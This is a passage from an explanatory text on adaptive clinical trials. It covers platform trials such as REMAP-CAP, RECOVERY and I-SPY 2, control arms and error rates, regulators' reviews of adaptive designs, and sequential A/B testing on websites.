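Both documents also call for comparing the trial before and after each adaptation. If the mix of enrolled patients or the drug's apparent effect changed suddenly, a leak might be the reason. This check can catch a large problem but will miss most small ones. In the running example, the drug was ahead by 10.6 percentage points among the first 170 patients and by 8.2 among the next 610. The two figures would have had to differ by about 17 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

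The aducanumab case showed that regulators' own records matter too. Over 12 months, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. The total is unknown because the agency did not keep a clear record of informal contacts. An internal FDA review found nothing improper in the contacts before Biogen applied for approval, but it criticised the agency for writing a joint briefing document with the company while the agency's own offices disagreed.

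The House committees recommended that the FDA document all substantive contacts with sponsors. The internal review had made a similar recommendation in May 2021, and the agency was still putting it into effect in August 2022.

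## Governing platform trials that run for years

Unlike the aducanumab trials and the vaccine trial, a platform trial can test more than one product and has no planned end. Treatments enter and leave while the trial continues, so the investigators can't list them all at the start. Instead, they write a master protocol with the rules that apply to every treatment, and add an appendix for each new treatment or group of treatments.

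### A core protocol with appendices

REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia in intensive care, divides its protocol into a core document and appendices. The core protocol, REMAP-CAP (2017), sets out who can join, the main outcome (death within 90 days) and the powers of each committee. Treatments appear only in appendices, one for each "domain", a category of competing treatments such as antibiotics or steroids. Each patient gets one option from every domain they are eligible for. Other appendices cover regional rules and the statistical model.

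Before the trial adds a treatment, a working group drafts the appendix, the international steering committee accepts it, the statisticians rerun the simulations, and ethics committees review the appendix. Hospitals can also leave out an option that their doctors consider wrong for their patients. Removing an inferior treatment needs no new simulations or ethics application. This difference makes sense because the reviewers have already accepted the removal rule but haven't considered the risks of a new drug.

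REMAP-CAP's *Current Protocol Documents* page warns that hospitals and countries may be using different versions. The permanent rules also change. In 2017 the investigators would call two treatments equivalent if there was a 90% probability that their death rates were within 3 percentage points of each other. By 2019 they had replaced this margin with an odds ratio between 1/1.2 and 1.2, which allows a gap of about 4 points when 30% of patients die. In a trial like this, pre-specification can only mean that investigators set a rule before using it to make decisions, rather than before the trial began. This is a weaker safeguard, and it depends on keeping the people who amend the rules from seeing the results. REMAP-CAP's steering committee stays blinded until the IDMC reports a conclusion.

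RECOVERY, a British trial that began with COVID-19, and I-SPY 2, an American breast cancer trial, differed in which decisions they left to people. In all three trials, the independent data monitoring committee (IDMC) and the statisticians serving it saw the interim results for each arm.

| | RECOVERY | I-SPY 2 | REMAP-CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Fixed odds | RAR within tumour subtypes | RAR within groups of patients |
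| Fixed in advance | Main outcome, method of randomisation, committees' roles | Thresholds for promoting or dropping a drug, maximum patients per drug | Statistical model, allocation formula, thresholds for conclusions |
| Decided later by people | Which drugs to test, how many patients each needed, when the evidence was strong enough | Which drugs to admit, whether to run a phase 3 trial | Which treatments to add, whether to confirm a result, what to do about equivalent treatments |
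| Who could say no | Regulator and ethics committee, to a new arm | Regulator and ethics committees, to a new drug; the regulator again, to its approval | Steering committee, ethics committees and hospitals, to a new treatment; IDMC, to an automatic decision |

### RECOVERY: fixed odds and committee judgement

RECOVERY, led from the University of Oxford, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. Its investigators could not estimate a sample size because nobody knew how many people would fall ill or die. They set no numerical threshold for success in the protocol's main clause on adaptation. In the April version of the protocol (RECOVERY, 2020), the most important task of the independent data monitoring committee (IDMC) was to judge whether the evidence on mortality was strong enough to "affect national and global treatment strategies". If it was, the IDMC would tell the steering committee,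 which would publish the results and change the trial's arms.

The steering committee closed the best-known arm, which tested the steroid dexamethasone, without seeing any results. Patients were twice as likely to be assigned usual care alone as dexamethasone. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) explain that the committee calculated the sample size during the trial. With at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care, the trial would have 90% power to detect a fall in the death rate from 20% to 16% at a two-sided significance level of 0.01. The committee stopped enrolling patients in that arm on 8 June, when more than 2,000 were on the drug.

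| Breathing support on entry | Deaths within 28 days, dexamethasone | Deaths within 28 days, usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

The investigators announced the preliminary dexamethasone result on 16 June, less than 100 days after they first drafted the protocol, and British hospitals adopted the drug the same day. The trial was fast mostly because it was large and simple. It ran in 176 National Health Service organisations and enrolled about a tenth of all British patients in hospital with COVID-19. The dexamethasone comparison enrolled 6,425 people in under twelve weeks. Staff filled in a single follow-up form for each patient.

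The investigators added an unplanned adjustment for age after noticing that the dexamethasone patients happened to be 1.1 years older on average. The raw death counts give a reduction of about 11% with a p-value of about 0.014, above the 0.01 limit used to plan the arm's size. With the adjustment, the reduction is 17% and the p-value is below 0.001. Adjusting was reasonable because age strongly affects the risk of dying from COVID-19, and the benefit for patients on ventilators is convincing without it. Horby and colleagues also published the unadjusted results, but the investigators could have avoided doubts about the adjustment by listing age in the first analysis plan.

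The drugs under test changed quickly. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* notes that an early protocol included interferon beta, which a later version replaced with the antibiotic azithromycin. The clause about the IDMC changed too, and by June 2023 it was no longer limited to evidence on mortality (RECOVERY, 2023). By then the trial had expanded to influenza and other pneumonia. RECOVERY now lists version 28 of the protocol, dated June 2025.

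### I-SPY 2: graduating to a larger trial

I-SPY 2 opened in 2010 to screen drugs that patients take before breast cancer surgery. The main outcome was whether tissue removed during surgery still contained invasive cancer, which researchers could learn within months, whereas relapses would take years to observe. They sorted tumours into eight subtypes. About a fifth of patients were assigned to the control arm, and a computer used response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) to divide the rest among the drugs, with separate odds for each subtype.

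A drug "graduated" if its predicted probability of succeeding in a 300-patient phase 3 (confirmatory) trial was at least 85% in at least one of ten target groups built from the subtypes. The investigators dropped a drug if the probability fell below 10% in all ten groups, and they could enrol at most 120 patients per drug.

Statisticians calculate the prediction by taking many pairs of response rates from the posterior, working out the power of the 300-patient trial for each pair, and averaging the results. In triple-negative cancer, which lacks the three usual drug targets, the combination of veliparib and carboplatin cleared the tumour in an estimated 51% of patients, against 26% of controls. If those rates were certain, the 300-patient trial would succeed more than 99% of the time. The predicted probability was only 88% because the estimates came from so few patients.

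A phase 3 trial of 634 patients then tested the two drugs separately. Tumours cleared in 53% of patients who had both drugs added to standard chemotherapy, 58% of those who had only carboplatin added, and 31% of those who had neither. The combination beat the control, as predicted, but veliparib added nothing. I-SPY 2 could not have shown this because it had tested the drugs only as a pair.

Neratinib graduated for one kind of HER2-positive cancer, but its predicted probability had fallen to 79% by the final analysis. Some decline is normal, as it is for estimates from trials that stop early for benefit. The company won American approval in 2017 for a different use, after surgery and standard treatment, based on a separate trial.

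Pembrolizumab did better. In triple-negative cancer, I-SPY 2 estimated that it raised the clearance rate from 22% to 60%. In phase 3 it raised the rate from 51% to 65%, a much smaller gain, partly because the control patients also received carboplatin. In February 2021 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 0 to wait for longer follow-up before deciding on approval. The FDA approved the drug that July, after further data showed fewer relapses and deaths. Five years after joining the trial, 87% of patients on pembrolizumab were alive, compared with 82% of controls.

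These cases support using graduation to choose candidates for phase 3, but not to replace phase 3. The 85% is a prediction about tumours at surgery, and neither patients nor regulators would accept that alone. In results reported in 2024 from the trial's successor, I-SPY 2.2, datopotamab deruxtecan graduated in combination with durvalumab for tumours with signs of immune activity, but not on its own.

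### REMAP-CAP: automatic triggers that people can override

REMAP-CAP leaves more to calculation. Angus, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *The Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP) study*, describe an initial design with 240 possible regimens, each combining one treatment from every domain. The formula in REMAP-CAP's *Statistical Analysis Appendix* (2019) sets the odds for each regimen in proportion to

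√(O / (n + 1)),

where O is the posterior probability that the regimen is the best for that kind of patient and n is the number of such patients who have already been assigned to it. Suppose there are only two regimens, with 100 patients each, and one has a 90% probability of being better. The next patient has a 75% chance of getting it. If the leading regimen already has 150 patients and the other has 50, the chance falls to 64%, because the trial now has more to learn from the smaller group. No treatment's share can fall below 10%, and a new treatment keeps an equal share until it has 25 patients.

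The statisticians update the analysis about once a month. A treatment counts as superior if it has more than a 99% probability of being the best in its domain and at least 250 patients in that group have been assigned to it. It counts as inferior if the probability is below 1%, or below a lower threshold in a domain with more than two options. Crossing a threshold is a "statistical trigger" for the IDMC to check the data and decide whether to declare a conclusion. If the IDMC declares a treatment superior, every eligible patient in the trial gets it. The IDMC can also override the allocation rule. Equivalence never changes the trial automatically, because two treatments with similar death rates may differ in cost or side effects.

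The REMAP-CAP investigators had planned for a pandemic years earlier by including a dormant group in the model for patients with a new infection. In February 2020 they activated it, adopted a faster outcome based on the first 21 days, and allowed weekly updates to the odds. They also announced that the IDMC could speak directly to public health authorities about important results.

Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, crossed the superiority threshold that autumn. In November the investigators stopped assigning patients in that domain to the control, but kept comparing tocilizumab with similar drugs. In the first full report, 28% of patients on tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 36% of controls, and the probability that the drug was better on the main outcome exceeded 99.9%. The domain eventually ran in 133 hospitals in nine countries, according to *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra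 in critically ill patients with COVID-19*.

Other domains closed before any treatment crossed a threshold, although Angus and colleagues had argued that the design avoids inconclusive results because randomisation continues until one does. On 17 June 2020, the day after RECOVERY's announcement, the steering committee closed the steroid domain for COVID-19 patients because it could no longer justify withholding steroids. The two dosing strategies had 93% and 80% probabilities of being better than no steroid. The simvastatin domain closed in January 2023 because there were too few new cases. Simvastatin had reached a 95.9% probability of superiority, and REMAP-CAP's *Results and Publications* page gives the domain's thresholds as 99% for superiority and 95% for futility. Randomisation can continue until the answer is clear only while there are patients to enrol and doctors willing to randomise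 them.

### Controls who enrolled before the treatment arrived

A shared control arm is one of the main attractions of a platform trial, but when a drug joins in the second year, many of the controls have already enrolled. These are the drug's non-concurrent controls, and using them is tempting. I-SPY 2's report on pembrolizumab included 69 patients on the drug and 181 controls, most of whom had enrolled before the drug joined.

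Suppose 300 controls enrol in the first year and 40% of them die. Care improves, and 30% of the 300 controls who enrol in the second year die. A useless drug joins the trial that year, and 30% of the 300 patients who receive it die too. The drug shows no effect against the second-year controls, but against all 600 controls it seems to cut mortality from 35% to 30%. With all 600 as the comparison, a useless drug like this would pass about one time in three, even if the test was meant to limit such false positives to 2.5%.

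The safest solution is to compare each drug only with control patients who could have been assigned to it at the time. This discards data from earlier controls, which would have reduced the variance of the estimate by a quarter if nothing had changed between the two years.

REMAP-CAP's statisticians try to keep some of that information by giving each 13-week block its own term in the model, which raises or lowers the risk of death for every arm alike. Controls from before a drug joined the trial can then help estimate its effect through another drug. If drug A ran in both years and drug B only in the second, the statisticians can compare B with A in the second year, and A with the controls in both. The model also assumes that neighbouring blocks are similar. It starts by assuming that the log odds of death typically change by about 0.1 between blocks, which is roughly 2 percentage points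 when mortality is 30%, although this assumption can be revised using the data.

That suits gradual drift better than a sudden change. When British hospitals adopted dexamethasone in a single day, a 13-week block would have mixed patients from before and after the change. The statisticians shortened the blocks to two weeks for COVID-19. Shorter blocks don't help if the new standard treatment changes how well another drug works, because the model's time terms assume that each change affects all arms equally. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance on master protocols recommends using concurrent controls for the main comparison. That seems right for approving a drug, while the modelled comparison is more useful for deciding which drugs to keep testing.

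### Errors across many arms

If a platform tests ten useless drugs, each with a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 22% if the results are independent. Robertson and colleagues call the probability of at least one such mistake the familywise error rate. To keep it at 2.5% for ten drugs, statisticians would have to cut each useless drug's chance of passing to about 0.25%, which would require many more patients. They would also need to know the number of drugs in advance, which is impossible on a platform with no planned end.

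Horby and colleagues made no adjustment for multiple tests. The usual defence is that ten separate trials of ten drugs would produce as many false positives on average, and nobody would ask their sponsors to share one error limit. It would be odd to make dexamethasone harder to approve because the same hospitals were also testing an antibiotic. In its draft, the FDA broadly accepts this defence for different drugs.

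The shared control arm creates a problem that separate trials don't have. If the controls happen to do badly, every drug looks good at once. Suppose two useless drugs share a control arm the same size as each drug's own arm. If one passes, the other has about an 18% chance of passing too, compared with 2.5% in separate trials. A control arm twice as large reduces this to about 11%. A regulator who sees two successes from one platform therefore has less evidence than two separate trials would provide, even though the error rate for each drug is still 2.5%.

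Repeated analyses are a separate problem because they raise the risk of a type I error. REMAP-CAP analyses its data monthly and has no final sample size, so this risk keeps growing for as long as a comparison stays open. The trial's simulations put the type I error of a two-treatment comparison at typically below 2.5%, but only for the 6,800 patients funded at the start. If the committees act on it, the equivalence rule should end most comparisons of identical treatments before the added risk matters. The investigators update the simulations whenever they add a treatment, and they could use those updates to check how long existing comparisons can safely run.

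### Money, committees and changing medicine

If standard care improves during a trial, the control arm can become unethical or irrelevant. After dexamethasone was found in June 2020 to reduce deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators, a drug that worked better than no treatment was of little use to these patients unless it also helped those already taking dexamethasone. A master protocol works well in this situation because investigators can add an effective drug to standard care and test the next drug on top of it. But each addition changes what new drugs are compared with, and earlier drugs may never be tested against the new standard.

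Regulators can also refuse changes. The FDA and European authorities review substantial amendments, and adding a new investigational drug normally counts as one. In 2022 the European Commission, the EMA and national agencies issued joint questions and answers on complex trials, and the EMA proposed a fuller paper on platform trials. ICH's draft E20 guideline does not cover platform trials, so sponsors working in several regions still have no single standard.

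Platform trials depend on continued funding, which no statistical rule can guarantee. REMAP-CAP began with European funding for about 4,000 patients, Australian funding for 2,000 and New Zealand funding for 800. The first reason its protocol gives for ending the trial is a loss of funding or other support. Precision Promise, a pancreatic cancer platform, attracted only two experimental drugs between 2020 and 2024, and neither showed a benefit. Berry reports that the charity behind it then brought in a new sponsor, which decided to restart the trial under another name. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) identified 11 platform trials that planned to use RAR. In October 2023, seven were recruiting, one had finished, one had not begun and two had stopped early.

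*The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that REMAP-CAP has enrolled more than 13,000 patients from over 300 hospitals since 2016 and produced results from nine domains. Almost half of the patients joined more than one domain, so each of them helped answer more than one question.

Committee members also change during a long trial. Someone who joins the IDMC in the eighth year inherits adaptation rules that others agreed to. New members could review the rules before they see any results by arm, and raise any objections then. Departing members know how unfinished comparisons are going, so their duty of confidentiality has to continue after they leave.

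Publishing a result also weakens blinding. When RECOVERY's investigators reported death rates for dexamethasone and usual care, they revealed how the usual-care patients were doing to people still making decisions about other arms that shared some of those controls. The investigators could hardly have kept a life-saving result secret to avoid this. Sponsors of long platforms can reduce this problem by fixing the sample sizes and analysis plans of the remaining arms before each announcement.

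## Judging what adaptive designs have achieved

Supporters of adaptive designs usually promise smaller, faster or cheaper trials. To check such a promise, a reader has to know what the trial is being compared with, because the choice of comparison can make the same trial look efficient or wasteful.

### Choosing the comparison

In the earlier example with Pocock's limits, a fixed trial needs 168 patients. A trial with five looks can use as many as 203, but it uses 115 on average if the drug has the planned effect. The table gives the saving for three ways the trial might go, and a minus sign means the trial uses extra patients.

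| What happens | Patients | Saving against the maximum (203) | Saving against a fixed trial (168) | Saving against the expected size (115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first look | 41 | 80% | 76% | 64% |
| Stops at the third look | 122 | 40% | 27% | −6% |
| Runs to the end | 203 | 0% | −21% | −77% |

Comparing a trial's actual size with its maximum makes the design look better than it is, since a trial can hardly ever exceed its maximum. Comparing actual size with expected size can't show whether the design was efficient, because gains and losses should cancel out over many trials if the planners' assumptions were right. A fixed trial with the same power is a fairer standard for deciding whether to adapt at all. Anyone proposing a more complex adaptive design should also compare it with a group sequential trial. If a trial that uses response-adaptive randomization (RAR) averages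 115 patients, the same as the group sequential trial, it needs 53 fewer than the fixed trial but no fewer than the group sequential one.

A trial that uses fewer patients may not take less time or money. When outcomes take a long time to appear, many more people will have enrolled by an interim analysis than have outcomes to analyze. Stopping then may save follow-up visits without sparing those people the treatment.

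### Savings in trials that planned RAR

Wilson and colleagues screened 652 articles and trial records and found 65 trials that planned to use RAR, from the 1985 ECMO trial through 2023. Only 18 were phase 3 or combined phase 2 and 3 trials.

The reviewers could calculate the saving in sample size for 36 non-platform trials. The mean saving was 21.5% and the median 16.8%, and about a quarter of the trials saved nothing. The reviewers used the maximum size as the benchmark for 21 trials and the expected size for the 15 that gave no maximum. Nine trials ended up larger than their benchmark. Seven of those were measured against the expected size, and the other two exceeded their maximum by two patients each.

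No trial exceeded its benchmark by more than 6.8%. A trial that runs to the end should often exceed its true expected size by much more, as in the table, so some of the "expected" sizes were probably recruitment targets. The largest saving, 92%, came from a trial in a rare condition that closed after recruiting four patients. Without that trial, the mean saving falls to about 19.5%.

The data don't support the claim, made in an editorial by Robertson and colleagues, that RAR reduced the required sample size by 22%. More than 85% of the 65 trials also planned other adaptations, most often early stopping, and a group sequential trial with fixed randomisation can save this much. Some of the saving may not come from any adaptation. At most 14 of the 37 non-platform trials with results stopped early, yet among the 37, half of those with a calculated saving finished with samples about 17% or more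 below their benchmark. At least four trials must therefore have fallen that far below it without stopping early, possibly because of slow recruitment. To measure the effect of RAR itself, researchers would have to compare designs with and without RAR that have the same stopping rules and power. So far they have mostly done this in simulations.

Wilson and colleagues also report that no trial put more patients on the least effective arm than on the most effective one. Only 14 sets of results allowed this comparison. In most of the others, no treatment proved effective or the trial stopped for futility. Even if one RAR trial in ten favoured the worse arm, there would be a 23% chance of finding no such trial among 14. The comparison is also partly circular, because the results used to assign more patients to an arm also helped to decide which arm counted as best. A trial that by chance had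 misleading early results, and so assigned fewer patients to a good drug, might report that no drug worked or name the wrong one as best. Neither mistake would show up in this count.

### Whether the trials followed their plans

The reviewers checked 64 sets of results, 37 from single trials and 27 from five platforms. Response-adaptive randomization (RAR) actually took place in 59. The conduct matched the design in 39, clearly departed from it in one and was unclear in 24. Matches were much more common in platforms (23 of 27) than in single trials (16 of 37). Only 14 reports gave the allocation odds over time, and in 47 the reviewers could not tell whether the interim analyses had happened on schedule. None of the single trials adjusted its analysis for time trends.

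These gaps matter because a rule written in advance reassures outsiders only if they can find out whether anyone followed it. However, one of the review's figures on reporting seems to be wrong. Its abstract says that 71% of the trials lacked clear details of their statistical implementation, and Robertson and colleagues repeat this. According to the results section, only 19 of the 65 trials, or 29%, lacked them. The 71% in the abstract appears to be the share of trials that did give enough detail.

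### What European regulators accepted

Reviews of regulators' files cover designs that never reached publication. In *Adaptive clinical trial designs for European marketing authorization* (2014), Elsäßer, Regnstrom and colleagues searched the European Medicines Agency's letters of scientific advice from January 2007 to May 2012 and found 59 proposals for adaptive trials, nearly all confirmatory. Sponsors wanted to reassess the sample size in 43 of them and to drop arms in 19. The agency accepted 15 proposals, accepted 32 on condition that the sponsor dealt with its concerns, and did not accept 12.

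The regulators questioned control of type I error in 19 of the 59 letters. In the 41 most recent letters, which the reviewers examined in more detail, the regulators thought the sponsor had not justified the adaptation well enough in 12, warned of biased results in 12, and objected to too many interim analyses in only two.

One sponsor planned to start with three doses of a drug for diabetic kidney disease, drop one at an interim analysis and correct the final test for only two comparisons. The regulators did not endorse the test. The two remaining doses would have been selected from three using early results, so those results would tend to look too good, and the analysis had to account for all three doses. The regulators also doubted that the design would save much once the sponsor counted the time needed for the interim analysis and decision.

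In another case, the sponsor of a cancer drug wanted the option of waiting for 20% more deaths if the interim results were promising, and proposed a combination test with fixed weights, which is more flexible than the ordinary test. The extra deaths would come late in follow-up, and the fixed weights would reduce their influence, so the test could hide a fading of the drug's early advantage. The regulators asked for the ordinary test as the main analysis, with the combination test as a check. They also refused to let the trial stop for success at the first look, after half the planned deaths, because there would be too little evidence to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

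After its ovarian cancer trial had finished enrolling, a third sponsor asked to wait for 375 progressions or deaths instead of 254. It based the request on its own pooled data and on another study, in which patients on the control drug went about 50% longer without progression than the planners had assumed. The regulators saw no threat to the type I error and warned only of a small bias in the estimate.

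Collignon, Koenig and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, tried to find out what had happened to the 59 proposals by April 2016. They traced 31, of which 30 had started and 23 had ended. Nine had shown a significant effect on their main outcome, four had supported a European approval, and two had stopped under planned futility rules, about 16 and 51 months after enrolment began. The four approvals don't give a success rate for all 59 proposals, because the outcomes of the other 28 are unknown.

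At least 18 of the 31 trials kept some adaptive feature. In the 21 trials with both planned and final sizes available, the two were almost always close, even when the sponsor had planned to reassess the size. One trial's plan allowed a reduction from 1,566 patients to 1,202. Reassessing the sample size, the most popular adaptation, therefore seems to have served mainly as protection against a bad initial guess. That protection can be worth having even when the size doesn't change, but it is different from the savings that supporters advertise.

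### What the FDA received

Lin, Lee and colleagues, in *CBER's Experience With Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, surveyed adaptive designs submitted to the FDA's centre for vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. From 2008 to 2013, the centre's statisticians formally reviewed 1,225 applications to test a product in people, and 140 of these had adaptive features. Of those 140, 87 were for confirmatory trials, including 41 with ordinary group sequential designs and only two with adaptive randomisation.

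The statisticians had no major comments on 23 of the 87 confirmatory proposals and asked for clarification of the other 64, usually because detail was missing. In 15 of 35 proposals to re-estimate the sample size, the sponsor had not explained how it would do so. The 26% that drew no major comments is close to the 25% that the European agency accepted outright. This doesn't show that the agencies were equally strict, because the American group included many simple group sequential designs, which the European survey largely left out.

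Applications to the centre rose from 10 in 2008 to 40 in 2011, then fell. Lin and colleagues suspect that sponsors took the agency's label "less well understood" to mean "unacceptable". The FDA's device centre received 201 adaptive submissions between 2007 and May 2013, according to the agency's *Progress in Achieving Our Vision of Patients First*. The review *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* counts 317 publications on adaptive drug and vaccine trials from 2010 to April 2020.

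The FDA runs a meeting programme, now extended through fiscal year 2027, for trial designs too complicated to check with formulas. The agency selects up to two requests a quarter, or at most 40 in five years, and meets each chosen sponsor twice. Sponsors must agree beforehand which details the FDA may publish, so that others can learn from the design. Pink Sheet's *US FDA And Sponsors Resolve Disclosure Issues On Complex Trial Design Pilot* reported that the first four proposals covered neurology, pain relief and rheumatology. Selection does not mean that a drug will work, and one of the early candidates, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, failed.

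### Approvals that rested on adaptive trials

Two of the European approvals show what adaptation can contribute. The first was of propranolol for infantile haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels in babies. The trial compared four regimens with a placebo. After the first 188 babies, the monitoring committee could drop regimens, enlarge the trial or stop it. The growth had completely or nearly disappeared in 63% of babies on the highest dose for the longest time, compared with 8% on placebo, so only that regimen continued. In the final analysis, which combined both stages, the figures were 60% and 4%. Because this was the only pivotal trial, the sponsor had set the type I error at 0.005, as the FDA had suggested.

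The trial enrolled 460 babies and did not need to add more. With an effect that large, about 20 babies per arm would have been enough to show that the drug worked. The adaptive design was useful mainly for choosing among the regimens, and it also let the final comparison include babies from the first stage.

The second approval was for dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial began with seven doses, a placebo and an existing drug, sitagliptin. Every two weeks a computer updated the randomisation odds using a score that combined blood sugar, weight, blood pressure and heart rate. Two doses went forward, and both lowered HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, more than sitagliptin did, by margins of 0.71 and 0.47 percentage points. Collignon and colleagues call the use of RAR here controversial. The European regulators could accept it because the company also submitted four later phase 3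 trials of the chosen doses, so the approval did not depend on the adaptive trial's statistics alone.

The FDA licensed a vaccine against nine types of human papillomavirus (HPV) based on another trial that chose a dose and then tested it. The company chose the dose using immune responses to the four virus types in its older vaccine, then enrolled 13,380 more people and judged protection against the five new types. Using different evidence for the two decisions made the design unusually safe from bias, since luck in the first set of results would do little to improve the second. The vaccine reduced disease from the new types by 96% to 97% compared with the older one. Lin and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a general precedent because the researchers already knew a lot about the older vaccine.

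Robertson and colleagues also mention lemborexant for insomnia and lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease as drugs approved with pivotal evidence from RAR trials. Lecanemab first received accelerated approval based on a trial with RAR, but its full American approval followed a separate phase 3 trial with fixed randomisation.

### Trials that saved nothing

Pink Sheet's *Simulation Of Clinical Scenarios Important To Support Adaptive Trial Designs* reports that the FDA had approved only one drug supported by an adaptive design when agency statistician Sue Jane Wang told a meeting that the trial had saved neither money nor time. The trial still succeeded by the measure that mattered most to its sponsor, because the drug reached patients.

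Futility rules can fail to save anything if sponsors ignore them, and can mislead if their assumptions are wrong, as in the aducanumab trials. The FDA's biologics centre has seen several trials continue after crossing a futility limit that was supposed to be binding. It therefore asks sponsors to calculate the type I error as if the futility rule did not exist.

### What the extra planning costs

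None of these reviews records the financial cost of adaptation, so the best available figures are for time. European scientific advice takes 40 to 70 days. In the trials that Collignon and colleagues traced, the median time from the advice letter to the first patient was five months, but they had no fixed trials for comparison. The FDA's programme for complex designs allows eight months for acceptance and two meetings. Pink Sheet reported in *US FDA's Complex Trial Design Pilot May Change 'Ambitious' Timelines* that the agency said it may need longer.

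Much of the work goes into simulation. At least 43 of the 65 trials reviewed by Wilson and colleagues used it to study their designs, and the reviewers found almost no published code that other teams could reuse. One barrier to Bayesian designs that LaVange (2016) listed in *CDER and CBER Experience* is the time FDA reviewers need for extensive simulations.

Adaptive trials still take work after enrolment starts. Wilson and colleagues could count or estimate the planned interim analyses for 33 trials that used response-adaptive randomisation (RAR). Thirteen of these trials planned more than ten analyses, and one automated trial planned about 91, one each day for three months. Each analysis needs clean data and someone to check the result. A 2016 survey, *Adaptive Designs*, found that some institutions had had bad experiences and that staff needed more training, including in how to manage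 drug supplies. Kairalla, Coffey and colleagues (2012) argued in *Adaptive trial designs* that such complications could make the real advantages of RAR negligible.

A sponsor can estimate how many patients a complex design must save to make up for the extra time it takes to prepare. In the earlier 340-patient example, one look for futility saves an average of 90 patients if the drug is useless. At 20 patients a month, that is four and a half months of recruitment, and the rule takes little extra planning. A complex design that takes eight months longer to prepare would have to save 160 patients to finish at the same time. In a rare disease trial that recruits two patients a month, it would have to save only 16. Designing a trial also exposes nobody to an unproven drug, so a sponsor might reasonably accept some delay to spare patients. The case for complex designs is therefore strongest where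 patients are scarce, and 35 of the 59 European proposals were for rare diseases.

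## Sequential experiments on online platforms, without a regulator

An online company can start a randomised experiment within hours of an employee thinking of it, usually without outside permission, whereas a complex drug trial can need months of extra preparation before anyone enrols. In the simplest kind of online experiment, an A/B test, some visitors see version A of a page and others see version B.

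### How a website experiments on its users

When someone opens the page, software assigns them to a version at random. It usually saves a small file on their device so that they see the same version next time. The software then counts what they do, such as clicking or buying, and shows the running totals on a dashboard. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) describes how this worked in 2014 on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. Its customers could check the results and stop the experiment at any time, with no end date set in advance. They then usually sent all visitors to the version that had done best.

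Websites also use bandit allocation, often with Thompson's rule, to send more visitors to the version that is ahead. They typically update the shares daily or weekly. This exposes them to the time trends that trouble response-adaptive trials, because weekend visitors may be less ready to buy than weekday visitors. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (Kim, 2026) proposes carrying forward only the comparison between versions and estimating the general rate of buying afresh in each period. In data from 71 real experiments, the general rate varied about 25 times as much as the difference between versions. When Kim simulated such shifts, the usual method left the best version with less than half of the traffic in 7 of 20 runs, and the new method did so in none. The practical gain may be small, though, because in simulations based on the 71 real experiments, the two methods' expected clicks differed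 by no more than 0.1% in 58 of them.

Companies test their websites for effects too small for most clinical trials to detect. If 5% of visitors buy something, a company needs about 750,000 visitors per version to have 80% power to detect a rise to 5.1%. A large site can get that many in days, and the company can see most outcomes almost at once and withdraw a bad version by changing a setting. It may lose only some sales from a wrong decision about a button, so it can reasonably tolerate more errors than a drug regulator would. But some versions can affect people's moods or careers, and withdrawing them does not undo those effects.

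### Tests that allow constant checking

Checking a dashboard every day and stopping when the result looks good inflates the false positive rate, just as unplanned interim looks do in a trial. According to Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) in *Always Valid Inference*, this can more than double the rate with 10,000 visitors. They designed p-values that remain valid however often experimenters check and whatever their reason for stopping. A large commercial platform introduced the method in January 2015, although no regulator had asked for it.

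An always-valid p-value can be explained with a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and, as each visitor's data arrive, bets that the two versions differ. If they don't differ, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at $1 and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. The experimenter can therefore stop and declare a difference as soon as the gambler's wealth reaches $20, with a false positive risk of at most 5%. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far.

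A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true difference. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe the version that the software company Adobe adopted. After n visitors, the interval is

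observed difference ± s × √[ 2(nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²) × ln(√(nρ² + 1)/α) ],

where s/√n is the ordinary standard error and α is 0.05. The experimenter fixes the constant ρ beforehand, which determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest compared with an ordinary one. The guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples. With ρ = 0.028, the intervals extend this far on each side:

| Visitors so far | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
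|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.96 standard errors | 3.87 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 3.04 |
| 100,000 | 1.96 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.96 | 3.56 |

Maharaj and colleagues found that their always-valid test, which experimenters can stop at any time, needs two to three times as many visitors as a fixed test of the right size to reach the same power. But experimenters seldom know the right size. If they plan for an effect half as large as the real one, a fixed test uses about four times as many visitors as necessary, and the always-valid test will usually finish first.

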